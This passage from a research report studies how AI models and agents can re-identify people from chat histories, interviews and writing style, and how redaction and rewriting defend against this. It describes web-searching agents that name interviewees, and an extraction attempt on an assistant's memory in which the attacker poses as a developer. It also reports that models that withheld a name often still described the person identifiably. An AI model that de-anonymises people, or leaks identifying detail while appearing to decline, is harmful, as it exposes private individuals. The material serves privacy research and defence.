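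Pham and colleagues tested a different kind of link on a much larger scale. Some services forward a user's questions to a model without the account name or internet address, so the provider sees the text but not who sent it. The provider may still hold the same person's earlier chats from an ordinary account. Pham and colleagues treated the most recent quarter of two chat collections as anonymous and tried to match each conversation to earlier ones with known owners. They chose the known conversation with the most similar vector, or used a close variant of this method.

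The attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of WildChat users. In a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, it did so for 50% to 75% of only about 30 users. Programmers return to the same project repeatedly, which probably made their sessions easier to match even though the researchers had removed file paths, web addresses and project names. The attack worked less well with older records than with recent ones.

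These figures are for a false acceptance rate of 10%, meaning that the attack also linked one in ten people with no earlier chats to somebody else. Suppose 1,000 anonymous WildChat users have earlier chats on file and 1,000 don't. The attack would correctly link about 100 of the first group and wrongly link about 100 of the second, so at most half of its links would be correct. That may be accurate enough for adverts, but it would be very poor evidence against a person.

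### What the attacker needs to hold already

All these attacks compared anonymous data with a second source, whether that was a voter list, LinkedIn, published papers or earlier chats. A detail in a private history helps identify someone only if the second source records it too. Ruth's job and her son's school may appear on public pages, but her thyroid condition almost certainly doesn't, so it is of little use to a stranger trying to name her. Once the stranger has named her from the other details, though, they also know about her condition. Ko and colleagues make the same point about the AOL logs, where questions about illness, money and legal trouble become part of a named person's record.

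Someone can also make the link by accident while combining two sources for another purpose. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables, one anonymised and one not, in which exactly one person appeared in both. When the researchers asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 identified that person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these figures to 7%, 5% and 0%, and slightly lowered the agents' scores on the business task. When the task was to find a named customer for a fraud check, the same instruction cut Claude 4.5's score from 0.99 to 0.45. The tables held only ten people each, so a link was far easier to make than in real data. Still, a firm that received Ruth's coded history along with a customer list could identify her without meaning to.

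Some companies receive a user's text and identity together. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found 13 chatbot platforms that passed the title of a conversation or the user's prompt to trackers, which are code that advertising and analytics companies place on other firms' websites. On eight of these platforms, a single company also received the email address with which the user had registered, so it could connect the two directly. Google received both on at least four of the eight, followed by Meta and ByteDance.

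## Redacting and rewriting the text

A stranger can link Ruth's history to her name only through details that remain in the text, so an obvious remedy is to remove or change them. Who this protects her from depends on where the editing happens. If software on her phone edits her questions before sending them, the provider never receives the originals. If the provider instead edits a copy of its records before giving it to analysts, it still has the originals, and the editing limits only what the analysts see.

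### Masking what a program recognises

The simplest method finds certain kinds of words and masks them. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes how this works in a service that sends text to another company's model. Three detectors check the text. One looks for the account holder's name, which the service already knows. Another uses fixed patterns to find phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. The third is a named entity recogniser, a small model trained to find names the service has no record of, such as the landlord's. The software replaces each detected item with a numbered placeholder and uses the same one every time, so Mr Petrie becomes (PERSON 1) throughout. The model drafts a letter to (PERSON 1), and the service can put the real name back before Ruth reads it.

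Replacing names in a personal memory with reversible placeholders still lets the assistant do tasks that need those names, such as writing to the user's landlord. But anyone with the list that matches placeholders to names can restore them, so under the GDPR the text is pseudonymised at best.

Placeholders also make a question harder for a model to understand. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes software on the user's side that replaces private values with invented ones of the same type, then restores the originals in the reply. On 1,124 queries, this method scored 94.85% on BERTScore, which rates how closely two texts agree in meaning, compared with 81.59% for placeholders. In a trial with 100 queries, a model prompted to recover the original values recovered none. The trial tested only the replaced values, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the text would have identified the user.

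The main weakness of masking is that the remaining text can still identify someone, as Ruth's redacted rota showed. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that recognisers have trouble with implicit identifiers and context.

### Masking that follows the whole conversation

Because the software resends earlier messages each time, details from separate messages reach the provider together. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes a filter that keeps count of them. Each kind of detail has a weight w, such as 0.85 for a medical condition, 0.60 for a person's name, 0.50 for a location and 0.30 for an organisation. The weight counts for more with every other kind of detail in the conversation:

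score = sum over all kinds of: w × (1 + 0.3 × number of other kinds present)

When the score reaches a threshold, 2.0 in the main tests, the filter replaces the real values throughout the history with invented ones, then restores the real values in the reply. It never sends bank card or social security numbers, whatever the score.

Here is the score for Ruth's three messages, assuming that the detector treats the name of her tablets as a medical condition.

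| Message | Kinds of detail so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rota question | organisation | 0.30 |
| Medical question | organisation, medical condition | (0.30 + 0.85) × 1.3 = 1.50 |
| Letter to the landlord | organisation, medical condition, person, location | (0.30 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.50) × 1.9 = 4.28 |

The filter intervenes before the landlord letter is sent, but by then the provider has already received the names of the hospital, the school and the drug. This is a serious gap because Panjwani wants to protect users from anyone who can read the provider's request logs.

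Panjwani tested CAMP on four conversations written for the purpose and reports that it exposed no real details, while Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool, exposed three to six kinds of detail in each. CAMP's result can only cover what it sent after it began altering the text. In one conversation, the score had reached 1.5 by turn 3 but didn't reach 2.0 until turn 5, so some real details must have gone out unaltered. CAMP detects details with Presidio plus some extra patterns, so masking everything that detector finds, starting with the first message, would expose less than CAMP does. The advantage of waiting is that conversations with few personal details stay as the user wrote them.

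The score doesn't reflect how rare a detail is. Tarnley and London both count as 0.50, though Tarnley narrows the search to 50,000 people and London to about nine million. Replacing numbers can also make the answer wrong. If the filter replaces a salary with an invented one, the model will plan a budget around the wrong income, and restoring the names afterwards won't correct it.

### Rewriting in a loop against a simulated attacker

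A language model can detect that "renal ward" points to a nurse and reword the sentence. The simplest method is a single prompt, such as Anthropic's published PII Purifier (PII stands for personally identifying information), which instructs a model to replace identifying details with XXX. But a model working in one pass can't check whether its edits were enough.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, added that check by using the kind of inference they had earlier shown to be a threat:

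1. One model reads the text and tries to guess a list of attributes, such as the author's age, location and occupation.
2. Another model receives the text and the guesses, and rewrites the passages that gave the attributes away.
3. The first model attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it can no longer guess anything or reaches a set number of rounds.

After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex. The attacker then relied on subtler wording, which the second round removed. Participants in a 50-person study preferred the models' versions to those from Azure Language, Microsoft's commercial masking service.

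Later work tries to reduce the compute the loop needs. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge what it has lost. But a privacy score can miss the failures of small models. *GuardianAgent* (2026) ran the original loop on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and found that it scored well on privacy partly because some of its outputs were empty or contained only placeholders.

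### Replacing true facts with false ones

Software can make a personal detail false instead of vague. *IncogniText* (2024) rewrites a text so that an attacker infers a false value for a personal attribute, and it needs fewer rounds of rewriting than the method it was compared with. An attacker may be more likely to stop looking after finding a plausible wrong answer than after finding nothing.

The table applies both methods to two of Ruth's messages. The wording is invented, but it follows the steps above.

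| Method | Rota question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | "I work some nights and one early shift a week. When should I sleep if I'm busy every afternoon?" | "I started a new medicine recently and I'm sleeping badly. Could it be the reason?" |
| False facts | "I'm a security guard at the Fenwick depot. I have nights Monday to Wednesday and an early shift on Friday. When should I sleep if I collect my father from his day centre at three every day?" | "I started on cetirizine a month ago and I can't sleep after nights. Could the tablets be the reason?" |

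In the first round of the loop, the attacker would infer that Ruth is a nurse with a young child and a thyroid condition. If the rewriter removed the ward and the school but kept "collect my son at three", the attacker would again guess that she is a parent in the second round, so the rewriter would remove that phrase too. The resulting text reveals little about Ruth, but the model no longer has her work days or the times she has to be awake. It also can't answer the medical question without the name of the drug.

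The false version of the rota question still works, because the answer depends only on the hours, which haven't changed. But the false medical question is dangerous, because Ruth could receive a confident answer about the wrong tablets. Cetirizine, a hay fever drug, tends to make people drowsy, whereas too much levothyroxine can keep them awake.

### Scoring tools by who remains identifiable

The number of words a tool removes is a poor measure of privacy. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. A tool that masks only one of these statements removes half of the identifying words, but a reader can still work out the person's age from the other.

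In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore scored tools by the risk that remained after editing. They drew profiles from a large US census survey, choosing people whose combined details made them nearly unique, and added invented names, addresses and phone numbers to match. GPT-4.1 wrote medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meetings from these profiles. Most texts contained one direct identifier and five indirect ones, such as state, date of birth and occupation. After each tool had edited the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details.

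A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered either a direct identifier or enough indirect identifiers to have more than a one in five chance of picking the right person from the whole US population. Missing a rare detail therefore counts against a tool more than missing a common one. Living in Rhode Island, for instance, narrows the search much more than living in California.

The table gives the share of people who were still identifiable, out of 100 in each column. The texts in the last column contained no direct identifiers and only implied the indirect ones.

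| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure Language (recogniser) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio (recogniser) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with the PII Purifier prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Loop, given all 15 kinds of detail | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Loop, given 5 of the 15 kinds | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Azure was the best recogniser, and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt was the best single-pass model. Azure left fewer people identifiable, but partly by deleting a lot of harmless text, whereas GPT-4.1 removed identifying passages more precisely. GPT-4.1 was much weaker when identifying details appeared in unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting.

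The loop's results depended almost entirely on the list of attributes. With the full list, it beat every other tool on the plainly stated details, but with a third of the list it did worse than a single pass of GPT-4.1. A benchmark comes with such a list, but an assistant's history can contain any kind of detail, and nobody knows in advance which details will identify the user.

Risk also rose with the number of details in the text. When texts plainly stated nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, Presidio left 60% of people identifiable. A user's history with an assistant can easily contain more than nine. These results probably understate the current risk, because Krčo and colleagues used an older model as the attacker. They tried newer ones, but GPT-5 often refused to guess.

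Some tools also work badly outside English. When details were stated plainly, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about equally well in all three languages. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, using local identity numbers and addresses and texts in both Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia. They averaged the results for details in plain and unusual forms, and used BLEU, which is 1 for an unchanged text, to measure how much of the wording survived.

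| Tool | Identifiable, Malaysian English | BLEU | Identifiable, Bahasa Malaysia | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the PII Purifier prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |

In Bahasa Malaysia, Presidio destroyed most of the text and still left two in five people identifiable. OpenAI's filter kept the text almost intact but missed most people's details. The Malaysian test used only 100 profiles and population records from 2000, so small differences between tools are weak evidence, but the failures of Presidio and OpenAI's filter are too large to be explained by these limitations.

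### When the attacker can search the web

The attacker in RAT-Bench only recovers details about a person, and a formula estimates whether they would be enough to identify that person. Wen and Li tested whether agents could go on to find the person's name. They couldn't check the names found in Anthropic's interviews, so they built a test suite, AgentDoxx, from 822 synthetic interviews about real people whose names they knew.

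These people came from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions, and each had at least one working link to a web page about themselves. A model listed facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini used the facts to write an interview about AI at work. The eight core questions came from Anthropic's interviews. Descriptions such as "the hospital I work at" replaced direct identifiers, and reviewers removed any identifiers that remained. Thirty people tried to tell real interviews from synthetic ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

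Wen and Li then tested 15 configurations of current models as agents told to name the interviewee. Most could run up to ten web searches, with results from r/IAmA blocked. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews, and two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. For the six strongest configurations, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could still tell which answers to trust.

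Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, using what they had learned in training. When agents did search, the hard part was getting the person to appear in the results, which the best configuration managed in only 53.3% of interviews. Once the right name appeared, the agents picked it 91.2% of the time.

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attacker configurations had already identified the participant. The table gives the average accuracy across all 12.

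| Defence | Characters changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true attributes with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacker to respect privacy | none | 21.6% |

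Masking helps little against someone who tries several models, though the average does not show this. After masking, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as a description of a job combined with a project and a time period.

False attributes cut the attackers' average accuracy by more than half and defeated every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews, but at least one attacker still succeeded on the other 99 (69%). Some models identified the false details as inconsistent with the rest and treated them as transcription errors. Wen and Li also gave the defence the list of true facts about each person, which real software would not have.

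The privacy instruction gave the lowest average, but an attacker running an open-weight model can delete it. Its effect also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.5% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. Across all 12 configurations, the models withheld a name in 989 cases, but in 37% of those they had already retrieved the right name in their searches, which left it in the search log. In 58% of the 989 they still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find them with a search engine.

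### Why 48% in one test and 3.4% in the other

The 48% is far higher than the 3.4% that Wen and Li verified among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews. Much of the gap comes from the choice of people. The synthetic interviewees were all public figures with web pages, and the interviews drew on what such pages contained. Their most common occupations were journalist, filmmaker, founder or chief executive, professor and actor. The real interviewees were mostly ordinary workers, and some may have had almost no presence online. Among the public figures, the average configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor can be identified by their publications, while each film has many actors.

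The counting method also differs. Wen and Li had no list of true names for the real interviews, so they accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This rule excluded any correct name that appeared in only one run and could have accepted a wrong name that kept recurring. In the first pass, 124 interviews produced a confident answer, but in 60 of them the agent had only found Anthropic's published dataset. The real figure for those 1,250 people could therefore be higher or lower than 3.4%.

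Neither percentage is a good estimate for assistant users in general. Ruth would probably be about as hard for a stranger to find as the ordinary workers in the real interviews.

### Anonymising against a searching agent

The interviews that agents could identify are also a hard test for new defences. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, collected 53 of them from the Anthropic set, under a slightly looser rule that also accepted a match to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Their method, AURA, decides which passages to change separately from how to rewrite them.

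AURA first has a model with web access look for facts that could identify the particular interviewee, and adds them to a standard list of eight attributes. Staab and colleagues' loop then rewrites the interview to hide everything on the list. AURA uses this rewrite only to find which passages changed. It blanks out those passages in the original and has a model write several alternative fillings, leaving the rest of the interview unchanged. It then scores the alternatives and prefers those that reveal least, breaking ties by the amount of information lost.

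To measure how much information remained, Li and colleagues listed 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking something about an interviewee's background to something they said about their work or views. A separate model judged how much of this a reader could still recover. The table shows how many of the 53 people each attacker identified after each defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
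|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Loop, eight attributes | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, same eight attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list extended for each person | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

With the same eight attributes, AURA protected people about as well as the loop and kept 6.4 percentage points more information, though the margin of error runs from 0.1 to 12.7. The larger gain in privacy came from extending the list of attributes for each person. This fits the RAT-Bench results, in which the loop's performance depended on the list it received. The detailed prompt did worse than the short one, probably because it also told the model what to preserve.

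AURA worked about as well with open-weight models, so an organisation could do the rewriting on its own computers. But extending the list means searching the web for the person's details, which the search company would see. That may be acceptable for an organisation preparing a few hundred interviews for publication. A user who wants to keep a diagnosis from everyone would have more reason to object. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method will work against future models, and they recommend testing each release against several attackers.

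### Rewriting real chats and an assistant's memory

Results on interviews may not carry over to chats. Pham and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting against their attack on real chat collections. One masked identifiers and removed signatures, emoji and catchphrases, and the other pushed every message towards the same formal style. Neither noticeably reduced the share of users whom the attack linked. The attack compares what conversations are about, which both defences leave largely intact. It also needs to match only one of a user's conversations, so a defence that protects most of them can still fail.

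Pham and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds text to each conversation to mislead the provider's software about what the conversation is about. This made it harder to group conversations by author but had little effect on linking them to known accounts. A provider that looked for the added text could also find it.

Rewriting an assistant's memory to protect privacy also conflicts with personalisation. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a model play 300 users based on US census records. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant that summarised every session. When the assistant could consult its summaries, its replies improved, but an attacker could eventually infer more of each user's 24 attributes from the record. The assistant kept bringing up remembered or guessed details, and users confirmed them or let them pass, so a vague hint in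 one session could become a definite fact in a later one.

Kaneko and colleagues then applied Staab and colleagues' rewriting loop at two points. Rewriting each user message protected the record well, but the assistant lost nearly all of its improved continuity between sessions. Rewriting each summary before storing it kept most of the gain in helpfulness but lost most of the continuity. Instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them worked better than either. This reduced what the record revealed to about the level of an assistant that never consulted its memory, while helpfulness stayed the same and the assistant kept most of the continuity.

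The tests of these three remedies used simulated users and two open-weight models. The instruction also does not remove information that users volunteer, so it would not have kept the levothyroxine out of Ruth's record.

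## What anonymising a history costs the personalisation

The details that make a reply fit one person are often shared by few other people, so they also help identify that person. Removing them makes the user harder to identify but the reply more generic. How much the user loses depends on the request. Here is what Ruth's assistant would need from her history for four requests.

| Ruth's request | What the reply depends on | What the history could lose without harm |
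|---|---|---|
| Set out some recipes as a list | her preference for lists | everything else |
| Plan meals around this week's nights | which nights she works | the ward, the school, the tablets |
| Say whether her tablets could be keeping her awake | the name of the drug, her night shifts | the hospital, the school, her address |
| Write to the school in her usual style | her earlier letters, word for word | names and addresses, but not the wording |

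A preference for lists barely helps identify anyone, because millions of people share it. Many such preferences together reveal more. If Ruth's profile recorded ten independent settings, each shared by half of all users, only about 49 of Tarnley's 50,000 residents would match all ten (50,000 / 2¹⁰). But public sources rarely record such settings, so the settings would be of little use to a stranger trying to identify her.

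A vaguer fact would often be enough for the meal plan. "Works three nights a week" gives nearly as good a plan as the exact rota and applies to far more people. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested texts anonymised at five levels of strictness on several commercial models. Each stricter level made personal attributes harder to infer, while the text's usefulness declined gradually.

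The conflict is sharpest when the assistant has to write in Ruth's own style, because the wording it copies can also give her away.

### How LaMP measures the benefit of a history

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, has seven tasks. In each, the model receives an input along with the same user's past inputs and outputs, and is scored on how closely its answer matches what the user chose or wrote. The table gives results for FLAN-T5-XXL, an open-weight Google model, on six of the tasks. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the model's text and the user's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

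| Task | Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess which of two papers a researcher cited | accuracy | 0.520 | 0.699 |
| Tag a film as the user did | accuracy | 0.365 | 0.414 |
| Write an email subject line | ROUGE-1 | 0.362 | 0.482 |
| Write a news headline | ROUGE-1 | 0.163 | 0.182 |
| Write the title of a research paper | ROUGE-1 | 0.442 | 0.450 |
| Reword a tweet in the user's style | ROUGE-1 | 0.453 | 0.448 |

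The history helped most with citations and email subjects, probably because earlier papers and emails show what a person works on. It made the tweets slightly worse, but that may be due as much to the measure as to the model, since counting shared words is a poor way to recognise someone's voice. Salemi and colleagues themselves warn that such scores take no account of the user, but *Less Is Personal* (2026) still uses them for LaMP's writing tasks.

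### Imitating tweets from a rewritten history

Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, used LaMP's tweet task to measure how anonymising a history affects personalisation. LaMP's developers had ChatGPT reword one of each user's tweets, and the model being tested has to turn it back into something the user might have written, with the user's other tweets as a guide. Arefin and Hammad had Claude Sonnet 4 do the task twice for 250 of the 1,500 users in their data, once with each user's original tweets and once with a rewritten version.

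Claude also rewrote the histories. Its instructions were to remove demographic details, make cultural references general, remove or generalise personal details, replace niche references with broad terms, and turn slang into formal prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each rewritten history for remaining identifying material, and Claude revised those that Gemini flagged.

The table shows one user's results.

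| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Tweet to reword | "Although I have a lot to do today, I am currently feeling unoccupied." |
| Claude, with the original history | "i have loads to do today, but i'm so bored right now" |
| Claude, with the rewritten history | "Got loads to do today but just sitting here doing nothing lol" |
| The user's own tweet | "got a busy day today but i'm bored right now" |

With the original history, Claude's version shares six of the ten words in the user's tweet, including the lower-case "i'm". With the rewritten history, it shares only three. The "lol" in that version probably comes from Claude's general idea of how people tweet.

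Given the original history, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared Claude's tweet with the user's own and chose the one that seemed more personalised. The table gives the share of cases in which they chose Claude's.

| Judge | Original history | Rewritten history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 49.7% | 13.0% |

An average near 50% could mean that Claude's imitations were as convincing as the real tweets, or that the judges were guessing. With the original history, the judges agreed in only 53.0% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 49%. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the fall to 13.0%, because both judges' rates fell, though GPT-4.1's fell by 53 percentage points and Gemini's by only 20.

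The judges may also have known which tweet was real. They were prompted to answer "Para" or "GT", short for paraphrase and ground truth, and in some of their explanations they called the user's tweet the ground truth. This applied to both versions of the history, so it probably doesn't explain the fall.

Arefin and Hammad also asked the judges whether each rewritten history kept the meaning of the original. GPT-4.1 answered yes for 97.6% of the histories and Gemini for 92.0%, an average of 94.8%. These figures are the share of histories that passed a yes-or-no test, not the share of meaning that survived. The test was also loose, because the judges summed up each history in a single sentence, which could easily leave out a name or date that the rewriting had lost.

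A small human evaluation had a similar result. Fifteen postgraduate students chose which of two replies, one real and one written by Claude, sounded more like the person in a Twitter conversation. When Claude had worked from the original conversation, seven chose the real reply, five chose Claude's and three thought both fitted equally well. When it had worked from a rewritten conversation, 14 chose the real reply, one thought both fitted and nobody chose Claude's. The percentages match one answer per student, so each comparison apparently used a single example.

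The researchers also ran the tweet task on FLAN-T5 Base, a much smaller model. With the original history, the judges chose its tweets only 23.5% of the time. The word overlap between its tweets and the real ones hardly changed when it received the rewritten history, so it had apparently made little use of the original. A stronger model makes more use of a history, so anonymising that history can worsen its output more.

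The rewriting changed facts and style together, so the experiment can't show which change harmed the personalisation. The change in style is the more likely cause, because the task is to imitate style. Masking only the names might have done much less harm, but Arefin and Hammad didn't test that.

### What the tweet experiment leaves out

Arefin and Hammad did not run a re-identification attack on the rewritten histories, so their experiment shows how anonymising affects personalisation but not how well it protects privacy. The closest they came to measuring privacy was counting the histories in which a model still found each kind of revealing material.

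| Kind of material | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and informal style | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Details of personal life | 81.6% | 48.4% |
| Niche references | 66.0% | 3.2% |
| Cultural references | 62.0% | 2.8% |
| Age and other demographic details | 18.8% | 11.6% |

Anonymising almost completely removed three of the five kinds of detail, not the four reported in the paper. More than half of the histories with demographic details still contained some afterwards. Nearly half of all the histories still contained personal details, which matter most to someone trying to identify the author.

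Along with each history, Claude also received the tweet it had to reword. One tweet it wrote from a rewritten history still places its author in Australia, presumably because the original tweet did.

### Why writing style identifies an author

People make many choices in writing without noticing, such as how long their sentences are, how often they use commas, and how they use small words like "but" and "of". These habits tend to persist across subjects, so stylometry, the analysis of such habits, can be used to link a letter about mould to a forum post about films. The attack by Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on shared subjects, but researchers in stylometry treat a shared subject as a source of error and try to rule it out.

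In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise who wrote emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts, in collections of 50 to 150 authors each. Its five best guesses included the right author for 80% to 96% of new texts, though it could use subject as well as style. A simpler program, using only measurements of style and word choice, identified the exact author 34% to 46% of the time. A single random guess would be right 2% of the time or less.

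Those texts averaged more than 300 words each, while Ruth's three messages total fewer than 80 words. An observer also needs something she wrote under her own name. A stranger probably has no such writing, but her employer has her emails.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured how well rewriting a text hides its author. Their agent, built on GPT-4.1, compares news articles by features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. In one test, it had to pick out a suspected author's articles from a set in which half the articles were by that author. In the other, it had no suspect and named the three most likely authors.

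| Article the agent reads | F1 with one suspect | Right author among three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Rewrite guided by the agent's findings | 0.561 | 1.2% |

A plain paraphrase gave little protection against someone who already suspected a particular author, because it often keeps the sentence structure. For the guided rewrite, a model received a list of the habits that had revealed the author, much as in Staab and colleagues' loop. This brought the agent's score close to 0.5, the score of an uninformative method on the same test.

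These figures are for an attacker with up to 500 earlier articles by each author. With ten articles per author, the F1 on the original articles was 0.674. When the agent had to find candidates through web search alone, it never named the right author. Zhang and Zhang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the rewriting, or whether a model could still imitate an author from the rewritten articles. Their results and the tweet experiment suggest that changing someone's style enough to hide them also removes what a model needs to imitate them, but neither study measured both effects on the same texts.

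Claude's near-tie with the real tweets may also overstate how well models imitate ordinary people. Wang and colleagues gave six models five samples of a person's writing and asked for a new text in the same style. Software trained to tell whether two texts share an author judged that the person had written about 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails, 50% to 66% of the forum posts and only 17% to 21% of the blog posts. For news, the figure was over 93% even when the models had seen no samples, so the high score there is weak evidence of imitation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

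Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference, and samples on the same subject as the new text worked worse than random ones. If the same holds for assistants, Ruth's could learn her style from a few old letters that contain nothing private, without her giving it the rest of her history.

### Fitting the user without being intrusive

Many requests need facts about the user but no imitation. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 such requests from 150 synthetic users. Each user had 12 weeks of app records about clothing, food, housing and travel, modelled on anonymised logs from real people. One user asks for boarding advice with about two hours left before a flight. The records show the flight, a sunscreen spray bought at the airport and a night in a children's themed hotel room. A reply that combines all three warns about the aerosol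 limit and suggests priority boarding for the family.

GPT-5.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5, where 2 meant a generic answer and 5 meant one that combined several records to work out an unstated need. Without any records, the models averaged between 1.81 and 2.27. With the full log, Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 3.90.

All 19 models did better with only the records relevant to the request, which the researchers had picked out in advance, than with the full log. Kimi K2.6, for example, rose from 3.83 to 4.07. When a search program chose 30 records instead, 16 of the 19 models did worse than with the full log. Condensed notes made by Mem0 scored lower still, by 0.21 on average. Irrelevant records can therefore be held back without harming personalisation only if the software can identify them.

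Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 give each reply a "privacy" score, again from 1 to 5. It marked replies down for labelling the user ("You tend toward budget-conscious choices"), listing records that the answer didn't need, and lecturing. Models that personalised more tended to score lower on privacy, but six, including Kimi K2.6, scored above 3 on both measures. Four others, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, personalised well but scored below 3 on privacy, although all the models had the same instruction to avoid unnecessary disclosure.

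This score measures how intrusive a reply would feel, not the risk of re-identification. Every model received the user's full log before it answered, so tactful and tactless replies came from the same data. Such restraint could keep Ruth's thyroid condition out of a meal plan she shows to a colleague, but her provider, or anyone who obtained a copy of the log, could still read about it.

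## Replacing the history with a summary, profile or vector

Once software has condensed a user's conversations into a summary, profile or vector, the provider could delete the originals so that nobody can read them, and personalise from the condensed version alone. Developers already condense histories because long ones cost more to process and can distract the model. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* reports that people in the field commonly see condensing as a privacy benefit too, but finds that an outsider can still infer parts of a profile from the replies it shapes, whatever form the profile takes. ChatGPT keeps the chats alongside its summary, so condensing protects its users only from someone who can reach the summary but not the chats.

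### What condensing removes and what it keeps

Here is what happens to Ruth's details when software reduces her three exchanges to five fields.

| In Ruth's history | In her fields |
|---|---|
| Her own sentences | nothing |
| Renal ward at Tarnley General | nurse |
| Nights Monday to Wednesday, early shift on Friday | nights |
| Collects her son from Oakfield Primary at three | one child, primary school |
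| 14 Quay Street, landlord Mr Petrie | tenant |
| Started levothyroxine a month ago, sleeps badly after nights | thyroid condition, poor sleep |

The profile contains none of Ruth's sentences, so software that recognises people by their writing style can't identify her from it. It also omits details that came up only once, such as her landlord's name, and makes the rest vaguer. Suppose, as before, that Tarnley has 500 nurses. If a third of them have a child at primary school, three in ten of those rent their homes, and half of those renters work nights, 25 nurses match the profile. Only three matched the redacted text, because it mentioned the renal ward.

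Condensing a history also saves an attacker some work. Lermen and colleagues began their attack by writing a short profile of each account's author, which is much like an assistant's summary. Ruth's profile adds a diagnosis and also makes a passing complaint look like a lasting trait. She mentioned poor sleep once, a month after starting new tablets, but the profile records it without a date.

### A test with planted strings

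Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, 2026) measured how well condensing a conversation history hides the secrets in it. They took 500 sets of past conversations from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can answer questions about earlier sessions, and planted three sentences containing secret codes in each set, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". They drew the codes at random from about 5.6 billion possibilities, so a model that output one had almost certainly got it from the memory.

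The memory held the conversations in one of three forms: the user's own messages, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per session. For each query, the software retrieved one, three or six items by cosine similarity. The researchers tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, by asking what the assistant remembered about the user, and by posing as a developer who wanted a dump of the memory. They counted an attempt as successful only if it produced an exact copy of a code. To measure personalisation, they asked the benchmark's questions and accepted an answer if it was close enough in meaning to the expected answer or contained all of that answer's main words.

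The table gives averages over the three retrieval settings.

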